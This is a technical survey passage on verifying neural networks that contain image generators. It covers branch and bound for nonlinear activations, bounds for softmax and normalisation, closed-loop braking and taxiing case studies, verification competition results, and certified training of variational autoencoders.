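The method removes the need for a piecewise-linear output layer, but the rest of the generator still has to be piecewise linear. The digit generators had one hidden layer of 200 or 400 ReLUs before the sigmoids, and the CIFAR-10 generators had 4,096 hidden ReLUs and a small convolution. The sigmoid layer was therefore the only one that wasn't piecewise linear, and Marabou could handle everything before and after it exactly. The digit classifiers were also small, with at most 192 hidden neurons. Wu and colleagues say their method can't yet handle popular classifiers such as ResNet, because the piecewise-linear verifier inside the loop is too slow.

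The results with PRIMA show that refinement also works with several sigmoid layers, at least in small classifiers. Extending it to the other layers of current generators is harder. The slope formulas work only for S-shaped functions, which excludes SiLU and GELU, and the bound h depends on a single input, whereas each output of a softmax, a layer normalisation or an attention product depends on several. Wu and colleagues mention softmax as a possible extension but do not derive bounds for it.

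If a generator's only purpose is to describe inputs, it is simpler to replace the sigmoid with a piecewise-linear function and use existing verifiers, as Toledo and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues did. Wu and colleagues could have done the same, since they trained their own generators, and they did not test whether the sigmoid described the changes any better. Refinement is more useful when the generator already exists and the user can't change its sigmoid output.

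Other verifiers soon did well on the same kind of problem. The team behind Marabou submitted the sheared digits to the annual competition, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that α,β-CROWN proved 67 of the properties, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved 66, and Marabou proved 55. Each of the four refuted 5. Marabou's entry may not have used the refinement loop, so the results don't directly test that method, but they do show that piecewise-linear refinement was not the only way to handle a sigmoid output. The sheared digits were still a benchmark in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that Marabou did not take part that year and that α,β-CROWN could branch on general nonlinear functions as well as ReLUs.

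## Branching on arbitrary nonlinear functions with GenBaB

Counterexample-guided refinement covered only S-shaped activations and was slow because it ran a piecewise-linear solver inside its loop. In 2024, Shi and colleagues presented GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to any function that a verifier can enclose in linear bounds, including GELU, products and division. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN. However, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers typically split only piecewise-linear neurons.

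### Linear bounds for products, division and softmax

GenBaB represents the network and the requirement as one computation graph, with a node for each operation and arrows from it to the operations that use its result. It propagates linear bounds backwards from the margin h, as in the two-pixel example of the first section. If several operations use the same value, GenBaB adds their coefficients for that value before going further back.

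A new operation therefore needs only linear bounds of its own. For a product xy, with x between l_x and u_x and y between l_y and u_y, these follow from signs. Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y can be negative, so their product can't be either, and multiplying it out gives

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

The other combinations of limits give

xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y
xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y
xy ≤ l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y

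These four planes are the McCormick bounds. Bound propagation can use only one lower and one upper plane at a time. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) always used the two planes that are exact at x = l_x. GenBaB instead averages the two lower planes with weights α and 1 − α, does the same with the two upper planes, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The average gap between the resulting lower and upper planes is always half the product of the two ranges' widths, so the best weights depend on the rest of the network.

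A verifier can treat the division x/y as x times 1/y. For positive y, the curve 1/y is convex, so a tangent bounds it from below and a chord from above. Softmax then needs only exponentials, a sum and a division, and layer normalisation needs squares, a square root and a division. Bounding each operation separately is sound, but it ignores how the operations depend on each other. For example, the separate bounds on the softmax weights allow weights that don't add up to 1.

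### Where to split

The obvious place to split a ReLU is zero. For a smooth function, GenBaB looks for the split point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower linear bounds over the two resulting intervals.

For inputs between 0 and 4, the tanh curve bends downwards, so the lower line is a chord and the upper line is a tangent. A tangent at the middle of the range gives the smallest area between the two lines.

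| Split | Total area between the lines | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 0.46 |
| At the middle, t = 2 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| At the best point, t ≈ 1.28 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

The curve is almost flat beyond 2, so a split at 2 puts half the range in a section that straight lines already fit well. Moving the split towards zero reduces the remaining area by another two fifths.

Searching for the best splitting point during a proof would take too long, so GenBaB does it in advance. It tries every pair of limits between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01 and stores the best point for each pair in a table. During the proof, it looks up the nearest pair and splits in the middle if the table has no usable point. Building the table took 49 seconds for sigmoid networks and about 12 minutes for transformers, and the same table can be reused for every proof on the same network.

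The table for a function of one input takes 4 MB. A product of two inputs has four limits instead of two, so even with a coarser step of 0.1 there are about 100 million combinations, and the table takes 800 MB. A function of three inputs would need a much coarser step or compression.

### Splitting either side of a product

Either input of a product can be worth splitting, because the average gap depends on the widths of both ranges. If x lies between 0 and 2 and y between 1 and 3, the average gap is ½ × 2 × 2 = 2. Splitting either x at 1 or y at 2 reduces it to 1 in each half, and splitting both reduces it to 0.5 in each quarter. For a product on its own, the best split point is always the middle of the range.

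The two inputs differ in where else the network uses them. In an attention layer, every number in a query is multiplied by a number from each key, so splitting one number's range tightens the bounds on a whole row of products. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes its input step by step, the same stored value enters both a product and a tanh. GenBaB therefore splits the range of a value rather than an operation, and chooses the split point by summing the gaps of all the functions that use the value.

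### Which neuron to split

Even a small network has hundreds of neurons that GenBaB could split, and computing full bounds for each would use up the time limit. Splitting a neuron v directly changes only the relaxations of the functions that use v, so Shi and colleagues save time by recomputing those relaxations and reusing saved bounds for everything after them.

For one half of the split, this might give h ≥ 0.5 − 2v. GenBaB also saved a bound on v in terms of the network's input x during its first pass through the network, say v ≤ 0.1 + 0.3x. Substituting this bound gives h ≥ 0.3 − 0.6x, which is at least −0.3 for x between −1 and 1. This estimate skips the layers between v and the input. GenBaB makes such estimates for the candidate neurons, picks a promising one and computes proper bounds only for that split. Lagrange multipliers bring the new limits on v into these bounds, so the bounds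 account for which half the input belongs to.

BaBSR, an older rule for ReLU networks, goes back only one layer and then drops the terms that still depend on the neurons there. The difference is large on some networks. On a classifier with four layers of 100 sine neurons, a basic version of GenBaB that used an adapted BaBSR rule and split at midpoints proved 9 of 100 properties. Switching to the new estimate raised this to 56, and adding the table of splitting points raised it to 60.

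The table contributed much less than the estimate. Over twelve networks, it added at most 8 proofs, and never more than one on a sigmoid or tanh network. On the widest GELU network, the complete method and the basic version both proved 39 properties.

### Results by type of network

Shi and colleagues trained most of their classifiers on CIFAR-10, using adversarial training, and allowed each pixel to change by 1/255. They removed the images that simple linear bounds could verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. The table shows how many of 100 remaining images α,β-CROWN verified within 300 seconds, with and without splitting. "4×100" means four layers of 100 neurons.

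| Network | Without splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4×100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4×500 | 16 | 24 |
| Tanh, 4×100 | 25 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6×100 | 6 | 10 |
| Sine, 4×100 | 4 | 60 |
| Sine, 4×500 | 4 | 22 |
| GELU, 4×100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4×500 | 27 | 39 |
| LSTM, 4 steps, 32 neurons | 16 | 20 |
| LSTM, 4 steps, 64 neurons | 9 | 14 |

Splitting helped the sine networks most, probably because two straight lines fit a wave poorly before any split. The gains on LSTMs were small, and those on the other network types shrank as the layers got wider. More pixel noise can also cancel the benefit. At 8/255, splitting added only one proof on the 4×100 GELU network. On a small residual network with GELU, however, it raised the number of proofs from 24 to 74 at 2/255.

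Splitting helped less on eight older digit classifiers with sigmoid or tanh activations, adding between 0 and 9 proofs per 100 images. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose for splitting to fix, possibly because these networks, like most generators, were not trained to be robust.

The digit tests also cast doubt on the largest gain from counterexample-guided refinement. Wu and colleagues reported 96 proofs on the nine-layer sigmoid classifier, but an attack found real counterexamples for 8 of the 100 images, so at least four of the proofs must be wrong.

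In one test beyond image classifiers, a network outputs an operating plan for electric power plants, and the verifier checks whether the plan violates physical constraints that contain sines, products and squares. GenBaB proved 22 of the 23 properties, compared with 16 without splitting, and an attack found a counterexample to the remaining one. Because the requirement can be part of the computational graph, the same approach could in principle handle a decoder's squared reconstruction error.

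### Small vision transformers

The vision transformers in the main tests had one or two layers and three or six attention heads. The table compares GenBaB with a version that splits only the ReLUs in the fully connected parts. The last column gives the number of images that remained after the attack and the removal of easy cases.

| Transformer | No splitting | ReLUs only | GenBaB | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
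| 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Splitting greatly increased the number of proofs, but nearly all of the gain came from splitting the ReLUs. Also splitting the exponentials, products and divisions added only one or two proofs per network. This matters for image generators because their transformers mostly use SiLU or GELU and so have no ReLUs to split. The results on GELU classifiers suggest that splitting would help in these transformers too, but Shi and colleagues did not test a vision transformer with GELU.

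They also ran GenBaB on three single-layer attention networks from *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023). On the medium-sized network, it verified 455 of 500 digits, compared with 388 without splitting and 358 with Wei and colleagues' own method. On the largest, it verified only 232, although the attack had left up to 482 that might be verifiable.

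It is unclear how well GenBaB handles layer normalisation. The operations that Shi and colleagues list for their transformers include squares and square roots, which layer normalisation needs. But *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* reports that the two transformers the α,β-CROWN team submitted to the 2023 competition used batch normalisation instead. One had two layers and split each 32 × 32-pixel image into 4 patches, while the other had three layers and used 16 patches. Ladner and colleagues still list this benchmark in the competition three years later.

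### No guarantee of an answer

As with the sigmoid, no number of splits makes a smooth neuron or a product exactly linear, so GenBaB is not complete, unlike branch and bound for ReLU networks. On the four transformers, it left between 7 and 20 images undecided when time ran out.

### Tighter bounds for activations and softmax

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits a proof needs, and several groups improved them in 2026. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, give a recipe that works for almost any activation f. It takes a line of any slope m and shifts it up until it lies above the curve, which requires an offset of

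b = max over t of (f(t) − m·t)

Every slope gives a valid upper bound, so an optimiser can search for the best one. The 2018 dual for decoders contained the same maximisation, which has a formula for sigmoid and tanh. For SiLU and GELU, Kern and colleagues enclose the curve once between piecewise-linear functions and then solve the maximisation on those. Their method verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods.

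Treating SiLU as a single function also avoids the looseness of bounding its factors, t and σ(t), separately. For t between −2 and 2, interval arithmetic on the product gives a lower bound of −1.76, while SiLU never falls below −0.28.

Softmax has a similar problem. Wei and colleagues replaced the straight bounds on it with tighter curved ones, which *STR-Cert* (2024), a method for text-recognition networks, turns back into linear bounds by taking tangent planes. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, go further and compute the exact minimum of a weighted sum

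c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c_Kw_K

where the w's are the softmax weights and each score has a known range. If all the scores but one are fixed, moving that score in one direction always raises the sum or always lowers it (or leaves it unchanged). The minimum is therefore at a corner of the box of scores, which leaves 2^K candidates. Sorting the c's reduces these to K + 1, because some minimum has the highest scores on the smallest c's and the lowest scores on the rest.

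For example, let c = (1, 2, 4) and let each of the three scores lie between 0 and 1. Setting all three scores to 0 gives 2.33, raising only the first to 1 gives 1.85, raising the first two gives 1.89, and raising all three gives 2.33 again. The exact minimum is 1.85. Bounding each weight separately would give a lower bound of only 1.09.

On one set of attention networks with four tokens, this method certified 62.5% of the test cases, compared with 50.0% for α,β-CROWN's branch and bound. It took less than 0.1 seconds per case, while branch and bound took several minutes. But the minimum is exact only if the scores can vary independently, and in a real attention layer they all depend on the same input. On ten-class digit networks with 16 tokens and pixel noise of 0.02, the method certified only 12.9% of cases, compared with 3.3% for CROWN.

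### Tighter bounds for products and normalisation

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improved the bounds on attention products. The method writes the larger of the two lower planes as a ReLU expression and relaxes the ReLU, which gives an adjustable mixture of the two planes. This increased the certified radius by a factor of up to 3.6 on six-layer text classifiers but made little difference on single-layer ones. However, GenBaB already used the same mixtures, and Liu and colleagues compared their method only with the fixed planes from 2020.

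A different approach is to bound a complicated function as a whole instead of operation by operation. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this for the equations of motion of a system that a neural network controls. It computes upper and lower bounds on a grid over the function's inputs, and its branch and bound can then split either the grid or the controller's neurons. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits equations of motion with a few variables better than a normalisation layer with hundreds.

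In layer normalisation the difficult step is dividing by √(v + ε), where v is the variance. If the bounds on v reach down to zero and ε is 0.00001, a common choice, the factor 1/√(v + ε) can be as large as 316. A verifier can limit the damage by using what it knows about the result. The d normalised values (before any rescaling) add up to zero, and their squares add up to at most d. If one value is a, the others add up to −a, so their squares add up to at least a²/(d − 1). It follows that

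a² + a²/(d − 1) ≤ d

and so a is at most √(d − 1) in absolute value. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this limit in place of the usual √d. For two values the limit falls from 1.41 to 1, but for 1,000 values it falls only from 31.62 to 31.61. It also takes no account of the actual input range, so it can't get tighter when branch and bound splits that range.

The recent transformer experiments mostly avoid the problem. Liu and colleagues' standard text classifiers normalise without dividing by the standard deviation, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi say they did not test deep transformers with layer normalisation.

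## A transformer image generator in an emergency braking system

Cai and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Shi and colleagues applied to transformer classifiers, on an image generator with an attention layer. The generator stands in for the camera of a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle. As with the taxiing aircraft of Katz and colleagues, the proof requires a reachable set that covers many steps. Cai and colleagues describe their study as the first attempt at such an analysis for a system with convolutional and transformer layers. Much of their work went into tightening the reachable sets, and they tried this on the aircraft first.

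### Two sources of excess

The taxiing study's method overestimates the reachable set twice, first when it computes a range for the next state and again when it rounds that range up to whole cells. Cai and colleagues call these overestimates one-step error and multi-step error.

A system whose state is a single number x can show both. Suppose the controller outputs u = −0.5x and the next state is x + u = 0.5x. Let the cells have width 1, and start in the cell from 4 to 5. The controller's output then lies between −2.5 and −2. The earlier method adds the two lower limits and the two upper limits, so it puts the next state between 1.5 and 3. The true range is 2 to 2.5, a third as wide. This one-step error arises because the method allows u = −2.5 at x = 4, where the controller always outputs −2.

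Multi-step error comes from rounding each range out to whole cells. Even if the verifier finds the exact range after one step, 2 to 2.5, the method marks the whole cell from 2 to 3. The next step therefore gives a range of 1 to 1.5, although the true range after two steps is 1 to 1.25. This rounding happens at every step, and each step starts from the enlarged range left by the one before.

### Composing and unrolling

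The remedy for one-step error is to have the verifier bound the next state instead of the control signal. In the example, the verifier would receive x − 0.5x as one expression and could simplify it to 0.5x. Cai and colleagues call this composition and propose two ways to do it.

The first method adds the equations of motion to the network as an extra layer and uses α,β-CROWN to bound the result. The verifier must support every function in the equations, and even then the method can fail. The aircraft's heading depends on the tangent of the steering angle, which goes to infinity at 90°, so if the verifier's first rough bounds on the angle extend past 90°, the bounds on the heading are infinite. This happened when Cai and colleagues tried the method on the aircraft.

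The second method uses nnenum, a verifier that can analyse ReLU networks exactly. It cuts the starting cell into pieces on which the network is affine and keeps each output as a function of the input, which preserves the link between state and control. For the equations of motion, the method replaces each curve with its tangent at the centre of the piece and adds a margin for the error. Smaller pieces need smaller margins. Over a cell that spans 0.47° of heading, for example, the tangent to the sine curve is off by less than 0.00001. The method needs a moderately sized network whose only activation is ReLU.

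Unrolling reduces multi-step error by rounding less often. It copies the generator, the controller and the equations of motion several times and joins the copies end to end, so that one large network computes the state several steps later. In the example, two steps give 0.25x, and the verifier finds the exact range, 1 to 1.25, without rounding between steps.

A system could leave the safe region and return within three steps, so a three-step analysis must also check the states after one and two steps. The unrolled network is also harder to verify, because it has more layers through which relaxation errors can grow and needs a new set of latent variables for every step. Cai and colleagues therefore treat the number of steps as a compromise that depends on the system and the verifier.

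### The taxiing aircraft again

The taxiing study used a small ReLU generator, so nnenum could analyse it exactly. Cai and colleagues kept the original 128 × 128 grid and compared the earlier method, composition alone, and composition over two unrolled steps. The table gives the number of cells each method marked as reachable, first from a single starting cell and then from every state within 10 m of the centreline and 10° of straight ahead.

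| Method | One cell, after 1 s | One cell, after 2 s | Final reachable set | Machine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 18 | 55 | 661 | Not reported |
| Composition, one step | 13 | 40 | 383 | 51 |
| Composition, two steps | – | 25 | 240 | 3,955 |

The final set is the one that no longer changes from step to step. The earlier method's set is 175% larger than the two-step set, which makes the two-step set 64% smaller. (The paper's conclusion misstates this as a 175% reduction.) Composition accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Unrolling the second step removed another 143 cells but took 77 times as long as composition alone.

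The tighter sets did not change the result here, because the earlier method could already prove that the aircraft ends up near the centreline. They made a difference in harder tests. Cai and colleagues doubled the height and width of the cells, which quartered the number to analyse, and started the aircraft within 9 m of the centreline. The earlier method and one-step composition could not rule out the aircraft leaving the taxiway after 3 seconds, but the two-step method proved that it stays on. Cai and colleagues also tested a controller with less training, which steers back to the centre more slowly. With this controller, the earlier method failed at 15 seconds and both new methods succeeded.

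### A car that brakes for a stopped vehicle

The state of the braking system is the distance d to the stopped vehicle and the car's speed v. In one time step of length Δt, normally 0.05 seconds, they change as follows:

d → d − v·Δt
v → v − a·Δt

Here a is the deceleration, which depends linearly on the braking force the controller chooses. The car is safe if its speed reaches zero before the distance does. The published formula for a must use unusual units, because if it gave metres per second squared, a car at 10 m/s would need almost 4 km to stop.

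The controller uses a picture to estimate the distance, and a small ReLU network combines this estimate with the speed to set the braking force. The generator produces the picture from the distance and four latent variables, which account for everything else in view. Cai and colleagues built two versions of the whole system. The convolutional version has eight convolutional layers across the generator and the controller, and uses 32 × 32-pixel greyscale pictures. The transformer version produces colour pictures of the same size. Each has 24 times as many values as one of the aircraft's 128-pixel pictures.

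The second version is mostly convolutional, although it is called a transformer. It has 22 convolutional layers and only two attention layers, one in the generator and one in the controller. The design comes from an earlier model, the Self-Attention GAN. The generator enlarges a 4 × 4 grid of features to 16 × 16, applies attention to it, enlarges it once more and ends with batch normalisation, a ReLU, a convolution and a tanh. The controller's distance estimate passes through a sigmoid.

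Even so, the attention layers, the tanh and the sigmoid put this network well outside the piecewise-linear restriction. The published layer list includes no layer normalisation.

nnenum could not analyse networks of this size and kind. The equations of motion are linear, however, so Cai and colleagues could add them as an extra layer and use α,β-CROWN, which bounds attention by enclosing each product, exponential and division in linear bounds. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. For every cell they first ran simulations to see which cells the car reached. They then asked α,β-CROWN to prove that it could reach no others, and enlarged the set a little whenever the proof failed.

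### Why slower control was easier to verify

To decide which starting cells are safe, Cai and colleagues worked backwards from the crash states, as Katz and colleagues had done from the edge of the runway. They also ran 5,000 simulations from random points in each cell, and counted the cell as unsafe if any of them ended in a crash. The table shows the number of cells out of 10,000. (An appendix table in the paper swaps the labels for 20 and 5 decisions per second, and the main text has them in the order used here.)

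| Version and decisions per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional, 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional, 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer, 10 | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

The zero in the first row means that, at 20 decisions per second, the one-step method could not prove that even a car 60 m away and almost at a standstill would avoid a crash. The cause is rounding. In the cell with a distance of 59.4 to 60 m and a speed of at most 0.3 m/s, the car moves at most 1.5 cm in 0.05 seconds. This is enough to cross into the neighbouring cell, and the method then assumes that the car could be anywhere in it, up to 0.6 m closer. After 99 such steps, or about 5 seconds, the reachable set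 includes the cell next to the stopped vehicle, although the real car would have moved less than 1.5 m even without braking.

With two steps between roundings, the method could prove this cell safe, presumably because two steps of braking are enough to stop the car from anywhere in the cell.

Cai and colleagues then reduced the controller's decision rate. The car became slightly less safe, with the number of unsafe cells in simulation rising by 1.7% at 10 decisions per second and by 4.4% at 5. But the share of undecided cells after three steps fell from 38.7% to 7.4% at 10 decisions per second and to 3.5% at 5. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues had noted the same conflict between good control and easy verification for the aircraft.

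The number of cells proved depended almost entirely on how often the method rounded its results to the grid. Two steps at 20 decisions per second and one step at 10 per second both put 0.1 seconds between roundings, and they proved 384 and 390 cells. The three combinations with 0.2 seconds between roundings proved between 2,859 and 2,892. The two with 0.3 seconds, one of which used the transformer, proved 5,707 and 5,739. The number of network copies that α,β-CROWN had to bound at once made little difference, and neither did whether they contained attention.

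A finer grid would also reduce the rounding error. But halving both cell widths would quadruple the number of cells, and each extra state variable multiplies that number again.

### What the attention layers cost

At 10 decisions per second, the transformer version never crashed in simulation in 6,483 cells, and the three-step method proved 88% of them safe. The figure for the convolutional version was 89%, so the relaxation of attention evidently lost very little precision.

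The transformer version took far more computation to analyze. The three-step analysis took 374 machine-hours for the convolutional version and 3,609 for the transformer version. The transformer total equals about 150 days on one machine, or 22 minutes per cell. The one-step analysis took 21 times as long with the transformer as without it. Cai and colleagues spread the work over several machines with different hardware, so these figures are only a rough guide.

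The high precision is less surprising given how little the inputs vary. Within a cell, the distance changes by only 1% of its full range, and the latent variables hardly change. On such a small set, a softmax or a tanh is almost linear, so linear bounds fit it closely. The experiment therefore doesn't show that attention would be as easy to bound over a large latent region.

### Four draws in a billion

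Cai and colleagues trained the braking generator with latent variables from a standard normal distribution, but in the proof they limited each of the four to between −0.01 and 0.01. The probability that one such variable falls in this range is about 2 × 0.399 × 0.01 = 0.008, since the density near zero is 0.399. For all four it is

0.008⁴ ≈ 0.000000004

or about four draws in a billion. If the generator drew new latent variables ten times a second, a draw would land in the box about once every nine months.

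For any given distance, then, the proof covers practically one picture. It covers a continuous range of distances, so it can rule out that the controller misjudges a distance between two that a tester tried. But the latent variables are supposed to account for the appearance of the stopped car, the weather and other objects on the road. The proof holds these variables almost fixed, so a cell that counts as safe has been shown to be safe in practically one setting. The latent variables in the taxiing study could range from −0.8 to 0.8, which is 80 times as wide.

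Trimming the latent range to exclude unrealistic images would normally keep much of the distribution. For example, a box from −2 to 2 in each latent variable contains 83% of the draws.

Covering that larger box with boxes of the size that Cai and colleagues used would take 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, of them, and the verifier would have to analyse every cell of the grid for each one. α,β-CROWN can probably handle somewhat larger boxes, but Cai and colleagues do not report how much larger. They say that wider latent ranges, more latent variables and higher resolution will need better methods.

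The usual objection to proofs with a generator is also stronger here. Katz and colleagues measured how close their generated pictures came to the real ones. Cai and colleagues show a few real pictures next to generated ones but don't measure how close they are. Because the latent variables are almost fixed, a recall test would probably show that most real pictures are far from anything the proof covers. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, and offer the method as an addition to simulation and testing.

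### The competition's generator benchmark

Cai, ArjomandBigdeli and Bak also proposed a set of similar problems, called cGAN (for conditional generative adversarial network), for the annual verification competition. They argued that nearly all the existing problems involved classifiers and similar networks, and that nobody was checking the robustness of generators.

In these problems, a generator takes a distance and four latent variables and produces an image of a road with a vehicle at that distance. Its discriminator then scores how real the image looks and estimates the distance. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays within a given range whenever the five inputs stay within a slightly smaller one. For example, if the requested distance varies a little around some value, the estimate may vary around the same value by only a little more. The problems do not include a controller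 or a closed loop.

The property is about the generator, but the verification relies on the discriminator to measure distance. A generator that drew every vehicle too close would still pass if the discriminator had learned to make the opposite error. This possibility is hard to dismiss because the two networks were trained together. An independent distance estimator would be a better check.

The models include convolutional networks and vision transformers, with images of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* reports that they have 500,000 to 68 million parameters. The table shows how many properties each tool proved and refuted in that first year and the next two. The 2024 figures come from Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, and the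 2025 figures from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Tool | 2023: proved, refuted | 2024: proved, refuted | 2025: proved, refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 8, 13 | 8, 13 | 9, 12 |
| PyRAT | 8, 11 | 8, 13 | 9, 12 |
| NeuralSAT | 3, 11 | 8, 0 | 9, 12 |
| nnenum | 6, 11 | 6, 11 | 7, 10 |
| NNV | 3, 11 | 6, 11 | 5, 11 |
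| Marabou | 0, 13 | 0, 13 | Did not take part |

NeuralSAT's zero in 2024 is misleading. Brix and colleagues explain that the tool wrote its counterexamples in a slightly different format from the one the scoring program required, so the program counted them as wrong.

Marabou, the solver in Wu and colleagues' refinement loop, found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but completed no proofs. A good search is enough to find a counterexample, whereas a proof has to account for every layer of the network.

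A seventh tool, SobolBox, reported nine properties as proved in 2025, the same number as the three best verifiers, but it had not proved them. SobolBox samples the input region densely, refines the most extreme points it finds and reports a property as true if none of them violates it. Its developer describes such answers as unsound. None of the nine earned a penalty, however, which suggests that sampling is a good guide when a network has only five inputs and each varies little.

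### The transformer problems

The published tables give only totals for each tool, with no separate results for the transformers. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT settled all 21 problems in 2024, and they did so again in 2025 together with NeuralSAT, so they must have settled every transformer problem in the set. But the totals do not show whether the tools proved any of these properties or only refuted them, and a refutation does not show how well a tool can bound attention.

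The results for nnenum offer a weak hint. Its developers describe it as a verifier for ReLU networks, and the problems it left unsettled, four in 2024 and four in 2025, may well include the transformers. Each year, the leading tools proved two more properties than nnenum and refuted two more, so at least one of the proofs could have been for a transformer.

Two other competition benchmarks also place a generator in front of a second network, and they too have become easy. One uses the aircraft's generator and controller, and verifiers must check whether the steering stays close to a simple linear formula in each part of the state space. Five verifiers settled all 60 of its problems in 2025. The other is the set of sheared digits from Wu and colleagues. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each settled all 72 of its problems that year.

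The vision transformers in the photograph classification benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters, far fewer than any generator in the cGAN set. Yet in 2024 α,β-CROWN settled only 84 of the benchmark's 200 problems, and no other tool settled more than 11. Part of the reason is that the α,β-CROWN team had removed the easy cases in advance. The other reason is probably that 3,072 pixel values can vary independently in each of these problems, while a cGAN problem has five inputs. Even a large network can be practical to verify if its latent space has few dimensions and the latent region is small.

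## Training variational autoencoders to be certifiable

Most of the proofs so far are for networks that were trained without regard to verification. Certified training computes a provable bound at each training step and adjusts the weights to improve it. The resulting network is well suited to fast verification methods, often plain interval arithmetic, which can handle a sigmoid as easily as a ReLU.

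This section covers studies of how much worse an autoencoder's reconstruction can become when someone slightly changes the input image. The latent region is no longer fixed in advance, because the encoder's mean and standard deviation change with the image.

### A certified bound on the training objective

Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, trained an autoencoder on a worst-case version of its usual objective, so that the objective would stay high when every pixel changes by up to ε. The usual objective, the sum given in the first section, is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO) because its average over the latent noise never exceeds the log-probability that the model assigns to the image.

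Their bound starts with a box around the image. A layer Wx + b moves the centre c of a box to Wc + b and changes its radius ρ to |W|ρ, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For an increasing activation such as a ReLU or sigmoid, it is enough to apply the function to the two ends of each interval.

The encoder's last layer returns intervals for μ and for log σ². The exponential that recovers σ is also increasing, so if log σ² lies between l and u, then

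e^(l/2) ≤ σ ≤ e^(u/2)

The ELBO subtracts a penalty for each latent variable, ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1). Both μ² and σ² − log σ² are convex, the latter as a function of σ², so each is largest at an end of its interval. (The published formula for the smallest value of μ² is wrong when the interval contains zero, but the certificate needs only the largest.)

Suppose μ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and log σ² between −2 and −1. Then σ lies between 0.37 and 0.61. The penalty is highest at μ = 0.6 and log σ² = −2, where it is 0.75. For a noise value of −1.5, the latent variable μ − 1.5σ lies between 0.2 − 1.5 × 0.61 = −0.71 and 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.37 = 0.05.

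Interval arithmetic propagates this range through the decoder and its sigmoid output, which gives the largest possible squared error for each pixel. The bound holds for every draw of the noise, but its average over all draws has no simple formula, so in practice one has to estimate it from samples.

Condessa and Kolter used small convolutional networks with 50 latent variables. The table gives results on test images. Higher values are better, and ε is the pixel change used in training and in the certificate.

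| ε | Digits: ELBO | Digits: certified ELBO | CIFAR-10: ELBO | CIFAR-10: certified ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | −28.4 | – | −76.1 | – |
| 0.01 | −32.4 | −36.1 | −92.7 | −111.6 |
| 0.02 | −34.0 | −39.2 | −97.4 | −132.1 |
| 0.05 | −36.8 | −44.4 | −105.2 | −193.9 |
| 0.1 | −43.4 | −54.5 | −138.6 | −296.5 |

An attack that changed pixels by up to 0.1 lowered the ordinary digit model's ELBO from −28.3 to −114.0, but lowered the ELBO of the model trained at ε = 0.1 only from −41.3 to −50.1. The training therefore protects the model, but makes it perform worse when there is no attack. Its ELBO is lower, the digits it generates are less sharp, and on CIFAR-10 the generated images "degenerate into blurs". The certified values are almost identical on training and test images, which suggests that the model is too constrained rather than overfitted.

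Condessa and Kolter compared their method only with ordinary training, not with adversarial training, and did not report a certified value for the ordinary model at a positive ε. They also did not study the opposite attack, which makes an image unlike the training data look probable.

### Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, limited the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder. A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L such that moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L·d. It is 1 for a ReLU and ¼ for a sigmoid, the steepest slope of each curve. The bound depends only on L, so the function does not have to be piecewise linear.

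The constants of successive layers multiply. Suppose a decoder consists of a matrix that stretches vectors by a factor of at most 2, a layer of ReLUs, a matrix that stretches them by at most 3, and sigmoids. If the latent vector moves by 0.1, the value after each layer moves by at most 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and finally 0.15. The decoder's constant is therefore at most

2 × 1 × 3 × ¼ = 1.5

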